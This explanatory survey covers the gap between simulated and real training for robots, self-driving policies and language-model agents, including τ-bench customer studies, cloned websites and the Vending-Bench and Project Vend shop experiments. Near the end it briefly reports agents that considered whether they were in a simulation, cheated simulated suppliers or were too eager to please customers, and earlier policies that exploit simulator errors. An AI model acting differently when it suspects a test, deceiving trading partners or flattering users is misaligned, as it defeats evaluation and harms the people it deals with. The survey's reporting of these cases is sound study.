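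Policies exploit learned simulators too. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a simulated G1 learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, at which point the box teleported into its grasp. The researchers removed the error by running this policy on the real robot and training the model on the recorded data. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a less visible form of the problem, in which some policies kept improving inside the model while their real success rate fell.

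*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are nearly impossible to rule out. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) but J_real(π′) > J_real(π)

If small changes to a policy are possible in every direction, every simulator has a pair of policies that it ranks in the opposite order from reality. The only exceptions are when the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or when all policies score the same in simulation or in reality. The simulated and real scores are like two hilly landscapes over the same ground. Unless the steepest way up points in the same direction on both everywhere, at some point a step leads uphill on one and downhill on the other. A learning algorithm that takes that step raises the policy's score in simulation and lowers it in reality.

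The theorem also applies to hand-written rules, so it isn't a reason to prefer either kind of simulator. It doesn't show that training will find a bad pair or that the loss will be large. The paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation can't occur under a milder definition that allows small errors.

Training partly on real trials limits the harm from an inaccurate simulator. *ReCal-VLA* (2026) replays recorded actions through its world model to set how much weight the model's results get. On a real cloth-folding task, this method came within 2 percentage points of training only on the robot, while using 72 percent fewer robot trials.

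Learned simulators are also harder to repair than hand-written ones. Switching off one setting stopped the sliding in Habitat, but fixing the teleporting box required new recordings and retraining, and nobody could read the network to check for similar errors with other objects. Residual models fall between the two. An engineer can plot how much an ankle correction changes each command, but the correction may be making up for a wrong mass or friction coefficient elsewhere.

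### Fitted rules or learned worlds?

Robotics researchers disagree about which kind of simulator will be used for most robot training. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to develop as language models did, learning first by imitation and then becoming more reliable through reinforcement learning. Vedder argues that correcting a robot by hand on every new task would take too much human work, so it will have to practise in simulation, and has "a high degree of confidence" that traditional simulators built from real scenes will win. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes a commercial case for a similar approach, in which one real task becomes many simulated worlds that engineers can control and reuse. The company expects its generative models to become part of this process.

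In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, a podcast episode about the teleporting-box project, Paxton (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has yet to produce strong results in handling objects because such tasks are so hard to simulate accurately. Learned models are one way around this problem, though large ones are often too slow to train policies in. An earlier essay, *learned sims*, predicts that hand-built simulators will "hit a wall", as hand-built computer vision did before deep learning, because nobody can write rules for everything a robot may meet.

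Not all supporters of learned simulation want video models. At a July 2026 panel of six Chinese developers, reported in Huxiu's *世界模型六小龙论坛* (2026), two speakers said that models trained only on video lack essential physical information. The panel agreed on the need for models trained from scratch on physical data, including force and touch.

Recent results have weakened the claim that handling objects is too hard for written rules. Policies trained in rule-based simulators now fold real T-shirts and insert tightly fitting parts. But specialists had to rewrite the contact rules for cloth, which supports the worry about variety, because a household robot would handle many more materials than any team could write rules for.

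The two approaches can also be combined for speed. *SuperMimic* trains a humanoid's policy through a learned model that gets its data from a standard contact simulator. After three hours of training on one GPU, the policy outperformed one that had trained for seven days on 128 GPUs. The policy then ran on a real G1. Because the model learns from the simulator, it cannot correct the simulator's structural errors.

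For now, rules with learned corrections have the longer record on real hardware. The simulators for ANYmal, the NAO and the G1 all used hand-written physics for most of the robot and a neural network for what the physics missed. The real data they needed ranged from four minutes to a few hundred recordings. A direct test of the two approaches would give both the same recordings and the same number of engineering hours, train one policy in each simulator, and run both policies on the same robot. Benchmarks seldom make such comparisons. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) examined 160 benchmarks for a related question, whether policies that use world models outperform policies that don't. It found only 11 that set up an explicit contrast, and concluded that "we cannot yet tell".

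## Can training succeed in a simulator known to be wrong?

Calibrating a simulator or training a network to correct it requires recordings from the real machine and still leaves some errors. Researchers can also accept the errors and train a policy that works despite them. They do this by randomly varying the uncertain parts of the simulator or by leaving those parts out. Both approaches have worked on real robots. One four-legged robot reached its goal in all 15 test runs after training in a simulator that didn't model its legs. Simulated cars have learned to drive very well without human driving data, but their developers tested them only in other simulators.

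### Training across many settings

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new settings at random for each training run. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) writes the objective as an average:

π_DR = the π that maximises E[ J_θ(π) ], with θ drawn from p

Here θ is a list of simulator settings, such as the masses and damping of a robot's links, and p is the distribution the engineer chose for them. J_θ(π) is the return of policy π in a simulator with those settings. Engineers can also randomise how rendered scenes look. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, mention a drone whose vision-based controller was trained only on heavily randomised scenes of this kind.

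A policy with the best average score can still fail in conditions it was trained on. Suppose a simulated car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, and the friction coefficient is 0.8 on the 99 percent of roads that are dry and 0.4 on the 1 percent that are wet. Braking 7 metres away is safe only on dry roads. Braking 13 metres away is safe on all roads but loses 1 point for the delay, while a crash loses 50 points. Late braking loses only 0.5 points on average, so the policy with the best average brakes late and crashes on every wet road. If 10 percent of the roads were wet, late braking would lose 5 points on average and early braking would score better.

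Robust adversarial training avoids this by scoring a policy on its worst setting. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version that minimises the most a policy can fall short of the best policy for any setting. That rule selects early braking no matter how rare wet roads are, because early braking never scores more than 1 point below the best policy.

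Neither objective prepares the car for a road outside the range. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, stopping from 10 m/s takes 51 metres. A car that starts to brake 13 metres from the obstacle hits it at 8.6 m/s.

### Caution or adaptation

A car that always brakes 13 metres away is cautious, and this fixed policy works on every road in the range. An adaptive car works out which road it is on, for example with the brief brake test described earlier. If the test lowers the score by 0.1 points and 1 percent of roads are wet, the adaptive policy loses 0.11 points on average, less than either fixed policy.

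A policy needs memory to adapt, because the car's current position and speed don't reveal the friction. Many teams therefore use a recurrent network. The network isn't explicitly trained to estimate friction, but training can produce a policy that does so if that raises the average return.

Rapid motor adaptation, a method for legged robots published in 2021, trains the estimate separately. In simulation, the walking policy receives a short numerical summary of the true settings, such as the load on the robot's back and the friction of the ground. A second network then learns to predict that summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. This training is possible because the settings are known in simulation, so the correct summary is available. On the real robot, the true settings are unknown, so the policy uses the second network's estimate, which is updated as the robot walks.

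This estimate is based on past movements, so it can't account for a patch of ice the robot hasn't reached yet. Some caution is therefore useful even in an adaptive policy.

### What the theory promises

Chen and colleagues ask how much a policy can lose if it trains only with domain randomisation and never receives real data. They measure this shortfall as the best possible policy's real-world return minus the trained policy's real-world return, which is different from the performance gap. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return across the randomised simulators.

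Their central assumption is that one simulator in the set has settings that reproduce the real world exactly, though nobody needs to know which one.

Part of the proof is simple. Suppose the set has ten equally likely simulators, and some policy falls at most 3 points short of the best in each. Its shortfalls add up to at most 30. The domain-randomised policy has the highest average return, so its shortfalls can't add up to more than 30 either. No shortfall is negative, so no single one can exceed 30, whichever simulator matches reality.

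Chen and colleagues show that some policy has a small shortfall in every simulator. When the simulators differ clearly, the policy they construct takes the most informative actions, rules out simulators that don't fit the results, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. The bound on its total shortfall grows with the cube of the logarithm of the task's length. When some simulators are hard to tell apart, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the length. For a task 100 times as long, the bound is then about 10 times as large, so the bound per step falls to about a tenth. In the worst case, no policy can do better than this square-root growth.

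Without memory, a policy can't identify its surroundings, and in the worst case it keeps losing at the same rate for the whole task. The same can happen if mistakes are irreversible. The proofs assume that a policy can get from any state to any other in a number of steps that is limited on average, and Chen and colleagues construct a case without this property in which the loss grows in proportion to the task's length. For example, a robot that can't get up after a fall can't use what it learned about the floor.

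The theorems give no bound when the real world is outside the set of simulators, so they guarantee nothing if every simulator omits a real mechanism. Later work relaxes other conditions, but both Hu and colleagues and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) still assume that the real world is among the simulators.

### The cost of a wide range

Chen and colleagues' theory suggests a drawback to choosing very wide ranges when the true settings are uncertain. When settings vary continuously, the main part of their bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. Suppose a simulator counts as close only if ten independent settings all fall within narrow bands around their true values. Doubling every range halves each setting's chance of landing in its band, which makes a close match 1,024 times rarer and the main part of the bound 1,024 times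 larger.

That number is the most the guarantee allows a policy to lose, and real policies may lose much less. Hu and colleagues criticise the result on this point because training with continuous settings will hardly ever sample a simulator very close to the real one. Their own bound for adversarial training has no such factor, but it also grows with the complexity of the set of simulators.

Training with wider random settings can also worsen performance on real robots, though not in every task. In Sobanbabu and colleagues' tests, it made the Go2 much less accurate at jumping but slightly better at following tilt commands. The jump becomes cautious because it has to suit robots that are much heavier or weaker than the real one. Fitting the distribution of settings to real recordings can keep some variation with a narrower range.

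### Why varied numbers don't supply a missing mechanism

Widening the ranges can't fix a structural error directly, because every simulator in the set leaves out the same mechanism. Suppose the cautious car trained without a brake delay, but the real brakes act 0.2 seconds late. On the wet road it starts to brake 13 metres from the obstacle, travels 2 metres before the brakes act, and hits the obstacle at 3.7 m/s.

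The adaptive car can go wrong in a less obvious way. If it stops once from 20 m/s on a dry road, the delay makes it estimate the friction coefficient as 0.69 instead of 0.8. That estimate is well inside the training range, so it doesn't look unusual. The car then predicts that it will stop from 5 m/s in 1.8 metres, but it needs 2.6 metres.

Domain randomisation sometimes helps even when it doesn't vary what the simulator gets wrong, because a policy that tolerates one error may tolerate another. It helped in the NAO maze tests by Deng and colleagues, though less than a learned correction with a memory. In a simulated version of the tests, they used a policy trained on a moving point to control a four-legged robot. Without domain randomisation, the robot immediately hit a corner. With it, the robot reached the goal in the run shown in the paper, but strayed from the path the policy had produced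 in the simpler simulator.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

If a simulator's details are wrong, a designer can try to stop the policy from relying on them. Jakobi (1997) developed this idea in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* for evolved robot controllers, which can need hundreds of thousands of trial runs. The paper sets out conditions under which such controllers should transfer to a real robot, and a method for building simulations that meet them.

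The designer chooses the few features of the real world that the behaviour depends on, and models them with enough random variation to cover the modelling errors. Everything else in the simulator has no reliable counterpart in reality, so the designer changes it at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on it will then sometimes score badly.

This also suggests that varying the amount of noise between trials is safer than adding a fixed excess of it. In the earlier Khepera experiments, one network came to depend on sensor noise that was twice the real amount. If the amount had varied, that network would have stood still in the low-noise trials.

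Jakobi tested the method on real robots. A Khepera learned a simple memory task, and a robot at Sussex University with a camera on an overhead frame learned to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. Real conditions were extremely noisy, but Jakobi found that controllers that reliably did well in simulation were very robust on the robots. The method later worked on a legged robot with sixteen motors, whose combined effects are very hard to predict with a conventional simulator. The legged robot avoided objects and backed away from those it bumped into.

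The designer of a minimal simulation still has to know which features the behaviour needs. The list is short for steering towards a triangle, but for folding a shirt it would have to include how the cloth bends, slides and sticks.

### A simulated robot without legs

In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), Truong, Rudolph and colleagues tested whether a cruder simulator could produce better policies for walking robots that navigate indoors. The policies receive a depth image and the direction of the goal. Once a second, they output a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate.

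The team trained policies in two ways. With full physics, a walking controller converted each command into joint torques, and the simulator computed the legs' contact with the floor 240 times a second. With simple motion, the simulator moved the robot directly to where the command should take it, or left it in place if the move would cause a collision.

They then ran the policies on a real Spot, a four-legged robot, in a furnished office lobby of 325 square metres. For each kind of training, three separately trained policies each attempted five routes averaging 10 metres, making 15 runs. The path score is 100 for a robot that always reaches the goal by the shortest route, and failed runs count as zero.

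| Training | Simulated success | Real success | Real path score | Commands per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full physics in Habitat | 60% | 40% | 28 | 108 |
| Full physics in iGibson | 20% | about 67% | 47 | 77 |
| Simple motion in Habitat | 93% | 100% | 83 | 26 |
| Simple motion with measured errors | 80% | 100% | 89 | 23 |

The training in the last row used a small amount of real data. The team commanded Spot at random speeds, recorded 6,000 differences between the commanded and actual speeds, and added errors of that size during training. Simulated success was lower than without the errors, but the robot took more direct routes. The performance gap grew from 7 to 20 percentage points while the real results improved, which is another reason not to treat a small gap as the goal.

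The 15 runs weren't fully independent, since they came from only three policies and five routes in one building. If they had been, a difference as large as 15 successes against 6 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Simulated tests on 1,100 routes in 110 buildings support the result. For a smaller robot called A1, policies trained in iGibson with simple motion succeeded 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those trained with full physics, even though the test used full physics.

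Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulator is much faster, so in one comparison its policies got about 500 million steps of experience in three days, while policies trained with full physics got 50 million in seven. The full-physics policies also adapted to details of the simulated legs that differed on the real robot. The experiments don't fully separate these causes.

The simple simulator was also less wrong than it looks. Spot comes with its manufacturer's walking controller, which turns a speed command into leg movements and keeps the robot upright, so the robot moves roughly as the policy commands. Training with full physics had to use a different walking controller, because the manufacturer's is secret. For a robot with a poor controller, or a task that depends on the details of contact, leaving out the physics would remove what the policy needs to learn. Truong and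 colleagues name dexterous manipulation and walking itself as tasks that still require accurate simulators.

### Learning to drive from copies of oneself

Hand-written traffic rules are a large source of error in driving simulators. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with self-play, in which one policy controls every road user. Its simulator, Gigaflow, uses no recorded human driving or scripted scenarios. It places up to 150 road users, each with a series of destinations, on one of eight maps, which it stretches, skews and flips at random.

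To vary the traffic, the simulator randomises each road user's size, handling and reward weights. One driver may lose a lot of reward for running a red light and another very little. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers with unknown habits. This applies domain randomisation to people's behaviour instead of physical constants.

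Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy then outscored the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined them all and blamed the policy for five. They attributed most of the others to the simulated traffic or to scenes that began with a collision.

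The policy's results in nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA are strong evidence that it can move between simulators, but much weaker evidence about real roads. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from recordings, but versions of IDM controlled the other vehicles, and CARLA's traffic follows rules too. The policy also averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in Gigaflow, but every other driver there was a copy of the policy set to drive safely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that all their work was in simulation and that they largely left out perception.

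In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. They varied the strength of each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10 percent without telling the policy. In CARLA, a simulator where cars respond in a more complicated way, policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress. One of the two policies trained with it had no memory, so it tolerated the difference without identifying it. Here, varying the numbers did help with a mechanism that the training simulator lacked, probably because a driver can correct a steering error at the next step.

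Their better policy still completed only 84 percent of the distance on one set of CARLA routes and scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. It isn't a clean replication, since the networks were about a tenth of the size and the maps and rewards differed. But Sisask and colleagues found habits that would be dangerous in a real city:

- At some red lights, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the simulator penalised only crossing the line.
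- When two copies met at a junction where one had to give way, the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of 63 tests. None of the tests ended in a collision.
- Cars stopped for a waiting pedestrian at a crossing in 39 percent of tests.

The second habit is safe only because both drivers learned it. A human driver would expect the policy to keep going when it is on the main road and to wait when it is on the side road. Randomising the reward weights varied how careful the drivers were, but the reward included no penalty for ignoring priority, so nothing in training favoured the legal convention.

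Self-play may also matter less than the scale and variety of the training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single vehicle among mixed traffic and found no consistent advantage across six simulated tests.

### Mixing simulated and real data

Co-training is a practical compromise, in which a policy learns from simulated and real examples at the same time. When the policy learns by copying demonstrations, the training loss is a weighted sum:

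L = αL_real + (1 − α)L_sim

L_real and L_sim are the average errors on real and simulated demonstrations, and α is the weight of the real ones. With 50 real demonstrations and 5,000 simulated ones, weighting all demonstrations equally would give the real data only 1 percent of the total weight. Setting α to 0.5 makes each real demonstration count 100 times as much as a simulated one. If α is too high, the policy may memorise the 50 real examples, and if it is too low, the simulator's inaccuracies dominate training.

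Simulated and real demonstrations can make up for each other's weaknesses. Simulated ones can cover thousands of object positions that would take too long to set up in reality, while real ones show how the camera images look and how the gripper responds. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, report that adding simulated data improved performance on real manipulation tasks by an average of 38 percent, even though the simulations differed noticeably from the real scenes. Their tests included a robot arm and a humanoid.

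Training can also use simulated data first and then real data. In SPARR, assembly policies trained in simulation improved with a little extra learning on the real robot.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy by combining self-play with a model trained on recorded human driving. At each step, the policy gets more reward for actions that are likely under the human model, and a separate penalty keeps its choices close to the model's. The score on Waymo's measure of realism rose from 0.710 with pure self-play to 0.741. The distance between simulated and recorded paths fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres, while the collision rate hardly changed. A model trained to imitate people directly was still more realistic, at 0.766, but ran about a tenth as fast. Chang and colleagues measured all of this in simulation, so the policy's safety on a road remains untested.

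## Do software agents face the same gap?

Language models also work as software agents that book flights, answer customers and write programs by calling tools or clicking on web pages. Developers train and test many of these agents in scripted worlds, where the website or shop exists only as code. These worlds don't have to model physical effects such as friction, but their rules can still differ from the real ones. The difference is close to zero for writing code but can be large for dealing with customers. In one comparison, an agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with real people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated people.

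### What follows rules and what a model plays

In most of these worlds, ordinary program code keeps the records and computes how each click, order or payment changes them, while a second language model plays the people. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reports that early simulated users followed rigid written agendas and that the language models that replaced them tend to be too cooperative.

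| Scripted world | What written rules compute | What a language model plays |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned websites | Pages, accounts and the database | The user who sets the task and answers questions |
| τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents | Orders, bookings and the final score | The customer |
| Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business | Sales and daily fees | Suppliers and others who answer the agent's emails |

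A business game might use the rule that a vending machine sells q = 20 × (2/p)² cans a day at a price of p dollars. If each can costs $1, the best price is $2, for a profit of $20 a day. Suppose real customers care more about price, so the exponent should be 3. The best price is then $1.50, which would earn $23.70 a day, while an agent that still charges $2 would earn only $20. The wrong exponent is a parameter error. If real customers also message the shopkeeper to ask for a discount, the formula has a structural error, because changing the exponent can't add haggling to the simulation.

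### Practising on copies of websites

A half-trained agent on a live website could buy things or send messages by mistake. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft therefore built working copies of services such as email, calendars and marketplaces (*Fara-1.5*, 2026). They recorded people using a real service and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote a clone with its own database. People then reviewed the clone, usually three to five times, until it behaved like the service in the recordings.

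The clone's database makes it easier to check the agent's work. A program lists every row that changed during a run, and a language model judges whether the changes match what the task required. On a live site, the developers usually have only screenshots to check.

To test whether practice on cloned sites carries over to real ones, Awadallah and colleagues cloned Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. An agent trained on a little data from other sites completed 73.4 percent of tasks on the four live sites. Adding practice on the clones raised this to 83.4 percent, with gains of 5 to 13.5 points per site. The skills evidently transferred, although some of the gain may have come from more training data of any kind. The comparison uses only live scores, so it doesn't measure the gap in performance between the clones and the live sites.

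Clones leave out much of what happens on the real web. Awadallah and colleagues mention advertisements, delays and changing layouts. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections to its test sites, which older clones such as WebArena lack. *TimeWarp* (2026) uses several versions of the same site so that an agent can't rely on one layout. Both approaches closely resemble domain randomisation.

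Hidden rules are harder to copy. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent rebuilds sites from screenshots. A screenshot of a shop doesn't show what happens when two people try to buy the last item at once, so the agent has to make up a rule.

### Lee's argument about code and people

Lee extends the idea to office work in the November 2026 essay that contrasts walking with hammering. According to Lee, Go, programming and formal mathematics have tiny sim-to-real gaps because exact rules define them. A Python program follows the same rules in training as on a customer's server. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and are likely to accept a proof that passes. In the notation used for robots, T_sim equals T_real, so the dynamics gap is zero.

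Lee argues that almost every other white-collar profession involves dealing with people and the wider world, which are nearly impossible to simulate. Developers therefore can't give a model millions of simulated practice runs at being a lawyer or a salesperson. Lee concludes that AI will not cause the massive disruption that many people expect in those professions in 2027 or 2028.

The first half of the argument is strong, though it applies better to the rules of programming than to a programmer's job. A program can pass every test in the training environment and still not do what the customer wanted. Likewise, Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

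Go is also an unusually easy case for self-play, because a strategy that no legal reply can beat works whatever the opponent's habits. Success with drivers and colleagues, by contrast, depends on shared conventions, such as the priority rules that the self-play cars in Tartu never learned.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a useful test of the second half. It gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same document lists 17.9 percent for the previous version of Claude Fable, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

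A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress outside code and mathematics must be slow. It doesn't refute Lee's narrower point about people, though, because the index scores finished work and doesn't test whether an agent can find out in conversation what an undecided client wants. Much freelance work also happens inside software, such as 3D design programs, that has exact rules and behaves the same in training as on a client's computer.

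We also can't tell from the scores how the models learned. Practice in simulated offices may have helped, or the skills may have carried over from coding, where the simulator is exact. Either would weaken Lee's forecast for jobs whose product is a file. Tests that replace a simulated person with a real one give better evidence about jobs that depend on other people.

### Simulated customers against real ones

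In τ-bench, the agent works for a shop or an airline. It must follow written policies, look things up in a database and make changes for the customer. A language model plays the customer using short instructions, such as to return an air purifier. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent (GPT-5.2), database and scoring program stayed the same. This comparison is as well controlled as the Habitat experiment, which ran the same policies in a room and in its simulated copy.

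The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8 percent. With about 500 conversations per result, chance in picking the highest of 31 results would account for only 4 or 5 points of that 14-point gap.

The conversations show why people were harder to serve. About 29 percent of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers. In the air purifier task, the person gave a name and postcode, then an account name, and couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three.

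Other researchers had trained four models specifically to imitate users, and the agent did worse with these models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. An inaccurate simulated customer can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better.

The figure for humans is also biased, because Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-playing. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the rejected people were awkward but realistic customers, the true gap is wider than 14 points.

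The scoring rule is also questionable. People judged the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program recorded as failures. They also judged 33 percent of the conversations it recorded as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these people were probably wrong, since a customer sees only the chat and may believe a refund was issued when it never reached the database. But the program can also mark down a valid solution that its author didn't think of, and a more realistic simulated customer would not fix that.

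### When the errors cancel out

A second comparison found a small average gap despite large errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, chosen by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. It included three tasks at each success rate from 0 to 100 percent, so the simulated average was 50 percent by design. With participants in the United States, the same agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time.

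That is a gap of only 5 points, but the gaps were larger when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had succeeded with the simulated customer. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded with people only 39.0 percent of the time. Across all six groups, from zero successes to five, the average difference was 15.1 points, regardless of direction.

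Part of this is a selection effect. A task with a true success rate of 30.8 percent has a one-in-six chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed by chance. Chance doesn't explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent as easily, although each level had only three tasks.

Like the average driver in a traffic simulator, the simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results differed from the simulated ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

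The agent here was GPT-4o, which is much older than GPT-5.2, and both are well behind the best models of December 2026. A newer agent may be better at getting information out of a terse customer, which would narrow the gap, but these two studies can't settle that.

### Making the simulated customer more realistic

Telling the model to act more like a person has not worked well so far. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, while the share for people was 6 percent. The average error in predicted success, across tasks of different difficulty, rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

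Basing the simulated customer on records of real people may work better. In a case from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an agent serving a real customer exchanged an item for the wrong replacement. A simulated customer based on that interaction led the agent to make the same wrong exchange, while one without a persona got the right item. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is the right kind of test because it compares the agent's actions as well as whether it failed.

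Checks on simulated customers can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Four existing evaluation methods caught at most six of them, and some of the combined scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work. The team's own method caught all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults, which makes the result less impressive. When they applied their method to six simulators, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

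### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations, and the score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A run takes about 2,000 turns, according to slides from the AI Engineer conference (2026).

In the first version of the game, the human baseline was a final net worth of $844, including the starting money, according to an unsigned guide, *Vending-Bench* (2026). Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better on average, but all of them varied a lot between runs and sometimes went badly off course, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*. Among newer models, Agentpedia reports best final balances of $5,680 for Claude Fable 5 and $5,787 for Claude Opus 4.8. The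 guide estimates that a perfect player could earn at most about $63,000 in the second version, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes and set prices. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it talked to customers over Slack. It emailed Andon Labs staff when the shelves needed restocking.

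Anthropic found that the agent Claudius nearly succeeded but failed in curious ways. In a second phase, after changes to the set-up, it reliably found products, set profitable prices and completed sales. But it was still too eager to please, which Anthropic writes made it "a mark for some of the more adversarial testers" on the staff.

It is tempting to subtract the shop's results from the game's, but too much differs between them:

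| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One simulated year | About a month |
| Repetitions | Five runs per model | One shop |
| Buyers | A written demand rule | Anthropic staff, who could message the agent |
| Restocking | Part of the simulation | Andon Labs staff |

The real customers were also unusual, since they were mainly people who build the agent and enjoy testing it. Still, the comparison points to a likely structural error in the simulator. Customers simulated by a demand rule can buy less when prices rise, but they can't talk the agent into a bad deal. The second version of the game adds some of that pressure through dishonest suppliers.

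A fairer test would run one model in both the game and the real shop, with the same products and starting money. Andon Labs could also enter the real shop's past prices into the game and compare predicted sales with recorded sales. That would test the demand rule the way replaying a robot's commands tests a contact rule, though it would leave out the conversations.

Even if the demand rule were perfect, the agent might not behave as it would in a real shop. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Petersson of Andon Labs describes agents that considered the possibility that they were in a simulation when making business decisions. An agent that cheats a simulated supplier may be treating the deal as a game, much as Ofria's evolved programs behaved differently when they detected the test. Andon Labs has since given agents a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations to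 run, where the customers and losses are real.
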